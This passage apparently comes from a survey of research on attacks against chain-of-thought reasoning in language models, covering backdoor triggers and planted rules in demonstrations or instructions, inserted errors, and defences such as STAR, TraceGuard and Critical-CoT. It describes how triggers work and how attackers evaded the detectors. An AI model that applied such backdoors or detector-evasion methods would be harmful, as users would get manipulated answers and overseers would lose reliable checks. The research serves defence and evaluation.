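| Commands, same length | 0.78 | 0.80 | 23.9 | 6.7 |
| Commands, longer | 0.71 | 0.72 | 9.2 | 2.6 |
| Family relations | 0.93 | 0.72 | 5.7 | 12.9 |

Arithmetic is clearly the most fragile by the ratios, and family relations are among the more robust. But GPT-3.5 already solves 40 per cent of the family problems without any demonstrations, so it depends less on them. The order changes when the losses are measured against the gain from clean demonstrations. Inaccurate thoughts removed about 85 per cent of that gain in both arithmetic tasks and 28 per cent in both command tasks. In family relations they lowered accuracy by more than twice the gain, leaving the model less accurate than with no examples.

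The inserted errors also differ between the base-9 and command tasks. In base 9, an inaccurate thought such as 5 + 5 = 10 is what the model's ordinary arithmetic would suggest anyway, so the noise reinforces a habit that the demonstrations are supposed to override. The false steps in the command tasks don't match any such habit. Swapping the rationales between demonstrations lowered accuracy by 11.9 points on base-9 addition but had almost no effect on commands of the same length (32.8 per cent against 32.7). GPT-3.5 apparently learned something from those command examples that did not depend on matching each question to its reasoning. NoRa's result is therefore good evidence that false examples do great harm when the model has to learn an unfamiliar procedure from them, but poor evidence about arithmetic in general, since GSM8K requires no such procedure.

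### Mathematics, science and logic

von Recum and colleagues found little difference between domains when they interrupted reasoning models. Their science questions came from SciBench and JEEBench, collections of university-level and entrance-examination problems, and their logic questions from five BIG-Bench Hard tasks, such as tracking seven objects through a series of swaps. The one visible difference is in which change hurt most: paraphrasing in mathematics, and meaningless or unrelated insertions in science and logic.

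The three domains gave similar results partly because of the experiment's design. Every model had already solved every question, so clean accuracy is close to 100 per cent in each domain. This evens out differences in difficulty between the domains, and the majority rule hides moderate damage in all three. The experiment shows that a model can recover about equally well on logic and mathematics questions that it finds easy.

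Finding an error is a different skill, and performance on it does not follow the division between arithmetic and symbolic reasoning. When von Recum and colleagues gave models finished solutions, OpenAI's o3 located the first wrong step in 92.0 per cent of solutions that tracked shuffled objects and 91.0 per cent of those in multi-step arithmetic, but in only 64.3 per cent of word-sorting solutions. Object tracking and word sorting would both count as symbolic reasoning, yet o3's scores on them differ by about 28 points, while its arithmetic score nearly matches the higher of the two.

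### What a fair comparison has to hold equal

To attribute a difference to the kind of reasoning, an experiment would need to match the datasets in several other respects:

- Answer format. Open answers and fixed choices need comparing within one subject, as Peng's team did with mathematics.
- Base accuracy. Dividing by it corrects a target rate, but cannot repair a comparison like MATCHA's, where one dataset supplies mostly uncertain answers.
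- Difficulty of the target. Multiplying by 2.1, moving one letter along and inverting a yes are not equally easy, even for a model that follows the planted rule every time.
- Number of steps. A rate per step would allow for the extra chances to fail in a longer solution.
- Question filtering. Keeping the questions that one model answered correctly once lets through about half of its guesses on yes-or-no questions and almost none on open numerical ones.
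- Strength of the tampering. This includes the number of tampered demonstrations, the size of the permitted change and how plausible the inserted errors are.

No study here meets all of these conditions. The comparison of MathQA with CommonsenseQA comes fairly close, because both have fixed choices and Peng's team ran the same attacks on 500 questions from each. Which dataset was easier to steer depended on the attack, so neither mathematics nor commonsense is easier to steer in general. The claim about multi-step problems is plausible, but testing it requires short and long problems that the model solves equally often.

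Two narrower claims are better supported. Attacks that remove a model's reasoning do little harm on questions the model could answer without reasoning, and false demonstrations do the most harm where the model depends on them to learn the procedure. Neither claim depends on the domain. An answer-first attack would probably affect a commonsense dataset that required eight linked inferences much as it affects GSM8K, but nobody has tested this with the other conditions held equal.

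## Are more capable models easier or harder to steer?

Xiang and colleagues concluded from the BadChain attack that models with stronger reasoning are easier to manipulate. Peng and colleagues planted errors in partial solutions and concluded that models are more robust on tasks they do well. The two attacks require different things of a model, so both conclusions could be right.

### Planted rules and the case for "easier"

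Across all six datasets, BadChain's planted step appeared in 76.6 per cent of solutions from Llama 2, 85.1 per cent from GPT-3.5, 87.1 per cent from PaLM 2 and 97.0 per cent from GPT-4. Developers have long since replaced these models, so the figures matter mainly as the origin of the claim. The table, which is in percentages, recalculates the averages from the individual results, giving Llama 2 an overall rate of 76.0 instead of 76.6.

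| Model | Accuracy without an attack | Planted step, one chain of thought | Planted step, vote of ten | Planted step, leaving out name puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 57.9 | 76.4 | 75.6 | 83.7 |
| PaLM 2 | 66.4 | 82.5 | 91.6 | 91.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.1 | 81.9 | 88.1 | 83.8 |
| GPT-4 | 88.4 | 96.0 | 98.0 | 97.6 |

The trend is less regular than claimed. PaLM 2 was less accurate than GPT-3.5 but wrote the planted step more often. Llama 2's low average rate comes from the name puzzles, where it wrote the step in only 36 to 40 per cent of solutions. On the other five datasets it wrote the step as often as GPT-3.5, a much more accurate model. The claim therefore depends heavily on the GPT-4 results.

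Differences in set-up can also affect results more than differences between models. When Li and colleagues repeated the attack, Llama 2's average was about 30 points lower than in the original study, a larger difference than the original 20-point gap between Llama 2 and GPT-4.

Xiang and colleagues treat majority voting's failure to stop the attack as further evidence, since voting makes better use of a model's reasoning. But voting amplifies whatever most attempts do, whether or not the model reasons well. If each of ten attempts independently follows the planted rule 80 per cent of the time, at least six will follow it on 97 per cent of questions. If each follows it 40 per cent of the time, at least six will do so on only 17 per cent.

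The results partly fit this explanation. Voting raised the rate by 9 points for PaLM 2 and 6 for GPT-3.5, which already followed the rule in most attempts. On Llama 2's name puzzles, where most attempts ignored the rule, the rate fell from 40 to 37 per cent with one trigger and stayed at 36 with the other. It would have fallen much further if the attempts had been independent, but a model tends to repeat itself when it answers the same question again.

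The gap between models is larger with DarkMind, which puts the rule in an assistant's instructions. Averaged over CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA, Guo and colleagues measured an ASRt of 26.0 per cent for GPT-3.5, 30.4 for Llama 3, 67.9 for GPT-4o, 68.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 72.0 for o1. The next table shows the CommonsenseQA results, where the rule shifts the answer to the next letter. TSR is the trigger success rate.

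| Model | Accuracy without the rule | TSR | ASRt | ASRt ÷ accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 65.7 | 81.2 | 16.7 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3 | 64.5 | 61.1 | 13.4 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 73.0 | 85.6 | 67.2 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.8 | 85.5 | 66.5 | 0.90 |
| o1 | 75.5 | 90.3 | 68.5 | 0.91 |

A difference of about 10 points in accuracy cannot explain a fourfold difference in ASRt. GPT-3.5 would reach the target by mistake on about 9 per cent of the questions, so the rule added little. The model usually recognised the trigger but then failed to apply the change. The results for GPT-4o, Gemini and o1 are too close to rank, since each trial had only 100 questions.

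The gap between models was also wider for complicated rules. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 had a TSR of 93.5 per cent for the rule that turns plus into minus, but 62.5 per cent for the rule that changes one of the numbers in a sum. GPT-4o scored 100 and 96.0 per cent on the same rules. Guo and colleagues explain that the second rule requires the model to find the right number as well as the right symbol. Their instructions also told the models to keep the altered solution close to the honest one. GPT-3.5 often failed to do this but o1 succeeded, so the stronger model was also better at hiding the manipulation.

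### Planted errors and the case for "harder"

SEED-P, which begins the solution with steps from a slightly altered problem, gives the opposite ranking on GSM8K. When the prompt had no demonstrations but included an instruction to answer first, SEED-P made 29.5 per cent of GPT-4o's correct answers wrong, compared with 86.5 per cent of Mistral's. The table gives the results without that instruction.

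| Model | GSM8K: accuracy before | GSM8K: right answers lost | CommonsenseQA: accuracy before | CommonsenseQA: right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 52.0 | 80.4 | 61.8 | 76.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.1 | 42.5 | 68.0 | 62.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.1 | 41.8 | 80.2 | 38.4 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 19.1 | 73.4 | 60.5 |

On both datasets, the models that were more accurate before the attack lost fewer of their right answers. On CommonsenseQA, Qwen 2.5, with 7 billion parameters, was 7 points more accurate than GPT-4o and lost far fewer answers. Accuracy on the questions being asked therefore seems to matter more than a model's general reputation. The pattern is not perfect, because with demonstrations in the prompt GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than Qwen on CommonsenseQA (78.2 against 76.4 per cent) and still lost more answers (47.1 against 31.2).

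A second model writes the planted opening. Peng and colleagues found that stronger models were more effective at writing it and also more robust as targets.

Aravindan and Kejriwal tested a wider range of models with partial GSM8K solutions. The table shows the percentage of 100 problems each model solved when given wrong calculations, the most harmful of the five flaws they tested. Models whose developers do not publish their size are listed last.

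| Model | Parameters, billions | After a correct opening | After a wrong calculation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 3 | 80 | 22 | −58 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 | 95 | 39 | −56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 96 | 61 | −35 |
| Ministral 8B | 8 | 98 | 69 | −29 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 | 99 | 94 | −5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 235 | 99 | 96 | −3 |
| Mistral Large | 675 | 97 | 89 | −8 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 685 | 98 | 92 | −6 |
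| GPT-4o mini | about 8 (estimate) | 98 | 73 | −25 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | unpublished | 99 | 95 | −4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | unpublished | 98 | 99 | +1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | unpublished | 97 | 98 | +1 |
| GPT-5.2 | unpublished | 99 | 92 | −7 |

The five smallest models, counting GPT-4o mini, lost 41 points on average, and the other eight lost 4. Aravindan and Kejriwal summarise the relationship with a straight line:

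robustness ratio ≈ 0.415 + 0.194 × log<sub>10</sub>(parameters in billions)

A model ten times as large should therefore have a ratio about 0.19 higher. The line misses a jump in the ratio between 8 and 109 billion parameters, and predicts 0.81 for Llama 4 Scout, which scored 0.95. Some of the model sizes are also guesses, since the researchers assumed 500 billion, 1.2 trillion and 2 trillion parameters for small, medium and large closed models.

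Among the eight larger models, size explains little of the difference in accuracy loss. GPT-5.2, which the researchers assume to be the largest, lost more than Claude Haiku 4.5 or Llama 4 Scout. Its loss is unlikely to be due to chance. It missed only one problem after the correct openings, so at most one answer could have improved, and seven or eight right answers must have become wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5's gain of one point is small enough to be due to chance.

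Larger size helped models less against the other flaws. For changed units, the slope of the line was 0.065, a third of the slope for wrong calculations, and GPT-5.2 lost 8 points while Llama 3.1 8B lost 7. Some of those losses are questionable because many problems do not specify a unit. For false expert claims, skipped steps and extra steps, the slopes were 0.03 or less, mostly because even small models did well.

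### Swapping models in the middle of a solution

A strong model might recover from an error because it wrote a clearer solution before the error, or because it handles the error better afterwards. To separate these explanations, von Recum and colleagues had one model write the first 30 per cent of a solution, disturbed the text and let another model finish it. They used three open reasoning models: two versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, and Alibaba's QwQ, with 32 billion. The table shows majority robustness (at least five right answers in eight) as a percentage.

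| Model that wrote the opening | Finished by R1 1.5B | Finished by R1 8B | Finished by QwQ 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 1.5B | 65.3 | 90.8 | 97.1 |
| R1 8B | 67.5 | 94.0 | 98.4 |
| QwQ 32B | 67.1 | 93.8 | 99.3 |

Using the largest model instead of the smallest to finish a disturbed solution raised the score by 31 to 32 points, while using it to write the opening raised the score by 2 or 3. This is good evidence that recovery depends on the model that continues the solution.

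The size of the gap is less certain because the comparison doesn't include scores for undisturbed solutions, so some of the smallest model's failures may be ordinary mistakes.

QwQ and LG's EXAONE Deep, both with 32 billion parameters, stayed above 99 per cent on logic problems even after five wrong steps. However, larger models did not always need less extra text to recover. After an irrelevant paragraph from Wikipedia, the 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote 54 per cent more text than usual, the 32-billion version 159 per cent more, and the smallest version 665 per cent more.

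### Planted rules in newer models

Truong and Le ran BadChain-style demonstration attacks on two open models from 2025, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, and on the older 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. They were testing a defence, but also published results for the undefended models. The accuracy figures in the first column appear to come from GSM8K.

| Model | Accuracy without an attack | Planted step | Target answer | Accuracy under attack |
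|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 43.4 | 83.7 | 78.5 | 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.9 | 81.9 | 80.8 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.5 | 86.7 | 83.3 | 7.8 |

The newer models were about twice as accurate as Llama 2 but followed the planted rule about as often. The small differences between them are not meaningful, because a second set of results in the same paper gives GPT-OSS 86.7 per cent on GSM8K, 90.4 on CommonsenseQA and 88.6 on MATH. These results contradict the claim that susceptibility rises with capability, and they show that models trained to reason at length still copied a false step.

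Llama 2 solves only 43.4 per cent of the problems, so its target rate of 78.5 per cent would be impossible under the definition of Xiang and colleagues, which counts only 2.1 times the right answer. Truong and Le derive the target from the tampered chain of thought, so a wrong result multiplied by the planted factor also counts. Mistakes therefore no longer make a weak model look more robust, and most of the difference between weak and strong models disappears.

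The ranking changed when Truong and Le planted the rule through training data. Llama 2 wrote the step in 83.8 per cent of solutions but reached the target in only 15.1 per cent. Qwen3 wrote it in 98.9 per cent and reached the target in 85.2 per cent. GPT-OSS reached the target in 70.1 per cent. Truong and Le note that the poisoned training damages a model's reasoning, and Llama 2 had little accuracy to lose.

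### Copying a rule and noticing an error

Copying a rule and noticing an error may be separate skills that both improve with capability, which would reconcile the evidence. A more capable model would then be easier to steer with a planted rule but harder to steer with a planted error.

GPT-4o and Llama 3 allow a rough test, because both Guo's and Peng's teams used them, although perhaps not the same version of Llama 3. On GSM8K, DarkMind's planted rule, which multiplies the result, reached its target 92.5 per cent of the time with GPT-4o and 86.5 per cent with Llama 3. SEED-P overturned 19.1 per cent of GPT-4o's correct answers and 42.5 per cent of Llama 3's. These results fit the prediction that the more capable model follows a planted rule more often and resists an inserted error better, but the difference for the planted rule is small. On CommonsenseQA, DarkMind's rates were 67.2 per cent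 for GPT-4o and 13.4 per cent for Llama 3, and SEED-P's were 60.5 and 62.6 per cent. GPT-4o therefore followed the rule far more often but was hardly better at resisting the error, probably because a model has little to check a wrong step against in commonsense questions.

The prediction for rules also needs correcting. Capability seems to help an attacker only until the model can learn and carry out the rule. Multiplying a result is easy, and Llama 2 13B copied that step as often as Qwen3 did. Peng and colleagues likewise describe BadChain's success rate as close to 100 per cent on all their datasets. If that figure comes from their own runs, the planted rule worked on the same four models whose resistance to planted errors varied so much. Weaker models often failed at harder rules, such as moving an answer by a letter or changing one number in a sum.

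This explains why a model can be good at finding errors and still follow a false rule. In the error-finding test by von Recum and colleagues, the larger GPT-OSS model, with 120 billion parameters, located the first wrong step in 90.7 per cent of multi-step arithmetic solutions, compared with 44.0 per cent for GPT-4. Yet the smaller GPT-OSS model copied BadChain's step in more than four fifths of its solutions.

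An example from Truong and Le suggests why. GPT-OSS correctly counted nine toys, multiplied by 5 because the trigger phrase was present, and answered 45. When the researchers asked whether the steps contradicted the answer, it replied that the rule was arbitrary but consistently applied. To the model, a rule in the demonstrations looks like part of the task. The arithmetic is correct, so checking it does not expose the attack. The model would have to check whether the user intended the rule at all. GPT-4 sometimes rejected the planted step when Xiang and colleagues asked it to explain the trigger, so a stronger model might do this more often, but the results for GPT-OSS and Qwen3 show no sign of it.

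### Other explanations

The evidence that more capable models are easier to steer depends more on the choice of score than the evidence that they are harder to steer, because weak models look resistant when a score requires the exact target. DarkMind's arithmetic scores may avoid this problem. Llama 3 solved 21.8 per cent of MATH problems without the rule but reached the target on 54.2 per cent of the triggered problems. Either the triggered problems were much easier, or the scoring program compared the answer with the model's own result. With the same rule on GSM8K, ASRt was 79.5 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 100 per cent for o1, a much smaller gap than on commonsense questions.

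Differences in base accuracy can make more capable models look harder to steer than they are, because a weaker model gets more of its right answers by luck. If Mistral had a 52 per cent chance of solving each GSM8K problem, it would lose 48 per cent of its right answers just by answering again, without any attack. GPT-4o, at 93 per cent, would lose 7 per cent. Comparing overall accuracy before and after the attack avoids this problem. Under SEED-P, Mistral kept 16 per cent of its accuracy and GPT-4o kept 83 per cent, so the large gap between them is real. The two models in the middle swap ranks on this measure, with Llama 3 keeping 66 per cent and Qwen 2.5 keeping 58 per cent.

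The difference between chat and reasoning models cannot explain the SEED results, because all four models are ordinary chat models, but it may matter for recovery from errors. Von Recum and colleagues compared two Qwen3 models of equal size. The one trained to reason found the first error in 65 per cent of solutions on average over five tasks, and the other in 47 per cent. But reasoning training did not guarantee a high score. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 found the first error in 25.0 per cent of logical deductions, compared with 40.7 per cent for GPT-4.

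Reasoning training seems to offer no protection against planted rules. DarkMind worked about as well on o1 as on GPT-4o, and GPT-OSS readily copied BadChain's planted step. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) found average attack success rates of 42.5 per cent for reasoning models and 45.5 per cent for their non-reasoning counterparts on general security probes, which mostly do not concern reasoning errors.

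Aravindan and Kejriwal did not separate training method from size, and their larger models tend to come from different developers than the smaller ones, so the effect of size alone remains uncertain. Testing it would require models of several sizes from one family, trained in the same way. The problems in their study also took only 3 to 10 steps.

### Which models remain untested

Aravindan and Kejriwal tested flawed openings on GPT-5.2, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude models, but none of the demonstration experiments includes any of these. The newest results on rules planted in demonstrations are for GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-14B, which are small by 2025 standards. DarkMind's newest target is Gemini 2.5 Flash. The SEED experiments stop at GPT-4o, and von Recum and colleagues interrupted only open models with up to 32 billion parameters. None of these experiments includes the leading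 models of late 2026, so they don't show whether such models would question a planted rule or carry it out more accurately.

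## Can defences lower attack success without lowering accuracy?

A service could stop every attack on demonstrations by deleting the demonstrations, but its users would lose whatever accuracy those examples add. Testing a defence therefore requires measuring both the attack success rate and the accuracy on clean questions while the defence is running. Accuracy on clean questions matters because most users never face an attack, but the defence runs on every question. Some studies also measure accuracy under attack, because a defence may only replace the adversary's answer with a different wrong answer.

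Xiang and colleagues tried two defences against BadChain on GPT-4. One shuffles the order of the reasoning steps in each demonstration, to break the link between the planted step and the false answer. The other scrambles all the words in those steps. The table shows the share of solutions with the planted step (ASR) when the trigger is the string of symbols, and the accuracy when demonstrations without the planted step are shuffled the same way.

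| Dataset | ASR, no defence | ASR, steps shuffled | ASR, words shuffled | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, steps shuffled | Accuracy, words shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 97.0 | 37.7 | 0.4 | 91.2 | 83.6 | 53.5 |
| MATH | 82.4 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 71.5 | 60.6 | 48.6 |
| ASDiv | 95.6 | 37.8 | 0.8 | 91.4 | 84.5 | 55.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 99.6 | 63.4 | 5.3 | 86.2 | 86.4 | 82.4 |
| StrategyQA | 99.1 | 48.7 | 0.7 | 82.8 | 81.1 | 79.0 |
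| Last-letter concatenation | 92.6 | 75.6 | 20.9 | 97.0 | 83.3 | 61.8 |

Xiang and colleagues conclude that neither defence is effective. That is fair for arithmetic and the name puzzles, but on the two commonsense datasets, scrambling the words almost stopped the attack and lowered accuracy by less than 4 points. GPT-4 probably relies little on the examples' reasoning for these questions. However, the near-zero attack rates may overstate how well the defence works, because a model that imitates scrambled examples may write scrambled reasoning, in which nobody would recognise a planted step.

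Truong and Le retested both defences on GPT-OSS-20B and found larger losses in accuracy. On GSM8K, shuffling the steps lowered accuracy from 93.9 to 68.7 per cent, and scrambling the words lowered it to 31.6 per cent. On CommonsenseQA, scrambling lowered accuracy by 42 points, compared with 4 in the earlier test. They describe shuffling the model's responses too, so they may have tested a harsher version.

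### Repairing the examples

Shuffling damages good and bad steps alike. Zhou and colleagues try to remove only the bad ones, with the help of one demonstration that the user knows to be clean. Their method, CD-CoT, has four steps:

1. The model compares a noisy demonstration with the clean one and rewrites the noisy explanation, five times over.
2. A program discards any rewrite whose final answer has changed and picks two of the rest at random.
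3. The model answers the test question five times, using two prompts built from the rewrites and the clean example.
4. The most common answer wins.

The table gives GPT-3.5's accuracy on the NoRa tasks. The fifth column gives its accuracy when the prompt includes the clean example but the other examples are left unrepaired.

| Task | Clean demonstrations, ordinary prompt | Clean demonstrations, CD-CoT | Inaccurate thoughts, ordinary prompt | Inaccurate thoughts, clean example added | Inaccurate thoughts, CD-CoT |
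|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-9 addition | 46.4 | 60.7 | 13.1 | 33.2 | 53.7 |
| Base-11 addition | 23.9 | 31.0 | 8.1 | 16.3 | 28.3 |
| Commands, same length | 32.7 | 42.7 | 26.0 | 31.4 | 42.2 |
| Commands, longer | 9.2 | 12.3 | 6.6 | 7.5 | 11.1 |
| Family relations | 45.7 | 49.0 | 32.8 | 41.1 | 50.1 |

Accuracy rose even with clean demonstrations, but much of that gain came from voting. On base-9 addition, majority voting alone reached 61.5 per cent with clean demonstrations but only 18.5 per cent when they contained inaccurate thoughts, so the repair itself helps in that case. Asking the model to correct itself without a clean example lowered clean base-9 accuracy from 46.4 to 24.3 per cent.

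CD-CoT also needs a model good enough to do the rewriting. At the middle level of inaccurate noise, it raised Gemini Pro's base-9 accuracy from 21.2 to 76.7 per cent, but Llama 2's stayed at 2.7 per cent. When the noise was irrelevant thoughts, CD-CoT lowered the accuracy of Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, from 16.3 to 8.7 per cent.

CD-CoT would need changes before it could stop BadChain. Its second step can use a demonstration's answer to check the rewrite because NoRa's noisy demonstrations always end in the right answer. BadChain's tampered demonstrations end in a wrong answer, so CD-CoT would discard a rewrite that removed the planted step and keep one that preserved it.

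### Checking the finished reasoning

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, leave the prompt alone and look for reasoning that only the prompt could have produced. For each token, they compare its probability given the whole prompt with its probability given only the reasoning so far, which takes one extra pass through the model:

evidence = log(probability with the prompt ÷ probability without it)

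running total = max(0, previous total + evidence − 2)

The detector ignores the first ten tokens and raises an alarm when the total exceeds 8.5. Suppose that in the apple problem, the token that starts the multiplication has a probability of 0.9 with a tampered prompt and 0.001 without the prompt. The natural logarithm of the ratio, 900, is 6.8. After the detector subtracts 2, the total rises by 4.8, so two such tokens trigger the alarm. A token that is only three times as likely with the prompt lowers the total.

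Park and colleagues tested STAR against two BadChain variants and an attack through the system's instructions, on five of BadChain's six datasets (all but MATH). With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 5 per cent of clean inputs, STAR caught at least 98.9 per cent of attacks on the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3. It did worse on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, with a low of 40.7 per cent on the name puzzles. Some of the figures for that model cannot be right. On StrategyQA, the paper reports a catch rate of 99.4 per cent at that threshold and an AUROC (the chance that an attacked response scores higher than a clean one) of 0.83, but that catch rate implies an AUROC of at least 0.94.

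Honest reasoning also contains tokens that only the prompt could supply, such as the 23 apples, so the right threshold varies. For Qwen3 8B under the instruction attack on GSM8K, the AUROC was almost perfect, but the F1 score at the fixed threshold of 8.5 was 0.61. (F1 combines precision and recall in the same way as DarkMind's TSR.) Park and colleagues say the threshold needs calibration, but that requires clean examples, which the defender lacks under their own threat model.

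In *TraceGuard*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) give the finished reasoning to a second model, the verifier. It labels each step as supported or unsupported by the question and the earlier steps, then gives a verdict on the whole solution. In the apple problem, 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9 would pass, but 9 × 2.1 would fail because it has no basis in the question. The team first trained its verifiers on 4,000 labelled solutions, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct labels and verdicts.

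Guo and colleagues' strictest score gives credit for a correct verdict only if every step label is also correct. On attacked solutions, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 averaged about 60 before the training and 93.5 after it. GPT-OSS-20B without the training averaged 38. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which received instructions but no special training, averaged 99.7. It may have had an advantage, since it also wrote solutions for one of the study's training experiments and might find its own style easy to judge. Guo and colleagues prefer a small local verifier because using a remote model means paying for every check, waiting longer for responses and sharing reasoning that may be confidential.

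### Training the model to inspect its examples

Both detectors can withhold a bad answer but not correct it. Truong and Le's Critical-CoT retrains the model to solve the problem despite the attack. To make a training example, they add a trigger and a planted step to a demonstration and attach the same trigger to a new question. They give this prompt to an untampered model, Qwen3, with an instruction to look for suspicious steps. Qwen3 typically points out the planted step and then solves the question normally. They then train the protected model on the prompt and Qwen3's response, leaving out the instruction. Half of the training set is clean prompts with ordinary answers.

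A second stage of training uses pairs of responses. On attacked prompts, the model learns to prefer the careful response over the manipulated one. On clean prompts, it learns to prefer a plain answer over a false claim that the prompt was manipulated. The table shows what each stage contributed for GPT-OSS-20B on GSM8K.

| Training | Planted steps pointed out | Accuracy under attack | Clean accuracy | False alarms |
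|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 9.7 | 93.9 | 0.0 |
| First stage only | 92.6 | 87.9 | 76.5 | 13.4 |
| Second stage only | 24.3 | 91.7 | 92.0 | 0.3 |
| Both | 98.9 | 92.2 | 91.7 | 1.0 |

The first stage made the model treat clean prompts as suspect, and the second corrected this. The second stage alone gave almost the same accuracy under attack as both stages, although the model pointed out only a quarter of the planted steps. It apparently learned to omit planted steps without mentioning them, so the detection rate is a poor measure of resistance to attack.

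With both stages, the share of solutions containing the planted step fell from 81.9 to 0.4 per cent, and the share giving the target answer fell from 80.8 to 0.1 per cent. Against a backdoor installed through training data, the share containing the planted step fell from 97.9 to 0.6 per cent, but accuracy under attack recovered only to 72.4 per cent. Truong and Le attribute the incomplete recovery to the poisoned training. The poisoned model's score of only 74.4 per cent on clean questions before any defence supports this explanation.

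### What each defence needs and costs

| Defence | What the defender needs | Effect on clean questions |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | control of the prompt | up to 38 points of accuracy lost by GPT-4, and 13 to 71 by GPT-OSS-20B |
| CD-CoT | one clean demonstration and up to 20 model calls per question | 3 to 14 points of accuracy gained by GPT-3.5 |
| STAR | token probabilities and clean examples to set the threshold | 5% false alarms at the chosen setting |
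| Critical-CoT | the model's weights and a second model to write about 1,000 training examples | 0.7 to 2.2 points of accuracy lost, about 1% false alarms |
| TraceGuard | a trained second model and the full written reasoning | 7.0 to 14.1% false alarms for three small verifiers |

These requirements determine who can use a defence. Customers of a closed model cannot retrain it. Park and colleagues acknowledge that STAR is mainly for the companies that run such models, but suggest that customers could use the partial probabilities some companies disclose. TraceGuard cannot check reasoning that a company hides or that misrepresents the model's computation.

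False alarms do more harm with a detector than with Critical-CoT, because the Critical-CoT model still answers the question. If a service blocks every flagged response, a false alarm rate of 5 per cent lowers accuracy from 90 per cent to about 85.5 per cent. If one prompt in a thousand contains an attack, the detector raises about 50 false alarms for each attack.

Truong and Le argue that false alarms do little harm because the phrases their model ignores are irrelevant to the answer. That holds for GSM8K, but some users want a model to follow unusual rules. A shop might supply examples that add 20 per cent whenever a question ends in "including tax", and these would look much like a BadChain prompt. Clean accuracy on ordinary word problems does not measure whether the defended model would still follow the shop's rule.

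### Unfamiliar triggers, tasks and domains

Truong and Le say that their test triggers, the face-like symbols and a rare phrase, did not appear in the defensive training, but they give both as examples of training triggers. A further test with an everyday phrase avoids this problem. In that test, the defended model wrote the planted step in only 0.45 per cent of solutions. The defence also carried over between tasks. Models trained on arithmetic attacks and tested on commonsense ones, or the reverse, pointed out 90 to 97 per cent of the planted steps. Truong and Le report no false alarm rates for these transfer tests.

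TraceGuard worked better on new kinds of attack than on new kinds of problem. Guo and colleagues trained verifiers on clean solutions and attacks with hidden rules, then tested them on two unseen families of attack, openly stated false rules and explanations written to fit a predetermined answer. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, the strict score on the unseen families was within 1.3 points of the score after full training. Training it only on commonsense problems lowered its score on symbolic problems by 48.4 points. A 3-billion-parameter Llama trained the same way wrongly flagged 39.8 per cent of clean symbolic solutions.

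STAR needs no training, so it has no training domain. Park and colleagues tested it only on attacks through the prompt. They expect it to detect backdoors from training data too, but this remains a hypothesis.

### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who knows that STAR ignores the first ten tokens can move the planted step to the beginning. Park and colleagues tried this, and the attack usually became much weaker. On CommonsenseQA, its success rate against Qwen3 8B fell from 95.2 to 8.0 per cent. They conclude that an attacker cannot be both stealthy and effective.

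The StrategyQA results contradict that conclusion. Against Llama 3.3 70B, the altered attack succeeded 60.0 per cent of the time, and STAR, at the 5 per cent setting, caught 0.3 per cent of the attacks. Against the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, the attack succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time and STAR caught about a quarter. The attack may have kept working on yes-or-no questions because announcing at the start that the answer will be reversed does not disturb the reasoning in between. The experiment also covers only one way of evading the detector.

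Guo and colleagues gave their attacker more freedom by letting another model rewrite each manipulated solution up to 20 times, seeing only the verifier's verdict after each attempt. The model had to keep the wrong answer and the flaw in the reasoning. The verifier had caught all of the original solutions both before and after its training. After the rewriting, the trained verifiers missed 26.7 to 37.9 per cent of them, compared with 80 to 88 per cent for the untrained ones. Guo and colleagues accept that the training does not remove the risk.

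In a second test, the attacker could inspect the verifier's internal calculations but could only append a short string to the solution. It fooled the trained verifiers at most 2.2 per cent of the time. This attacker did much worse than the less-informed one, probably because it could not reword the reasoning. The 2.2 per cent is therefore not an upper limit for attackers who can inspect the verifier's calculations.

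Truong and Le report no test against an attacker who knows about Critical-CoT. They acknowledge that they trained it to notice abnormal phrases and did not study triggers such as the topic of a question. They add that existing attacks on reasoning mostly rely on explicit triggers. However, Thought-Transfer already uses the topic as a trigger, so an attacker could try an existing method to get around the defence.
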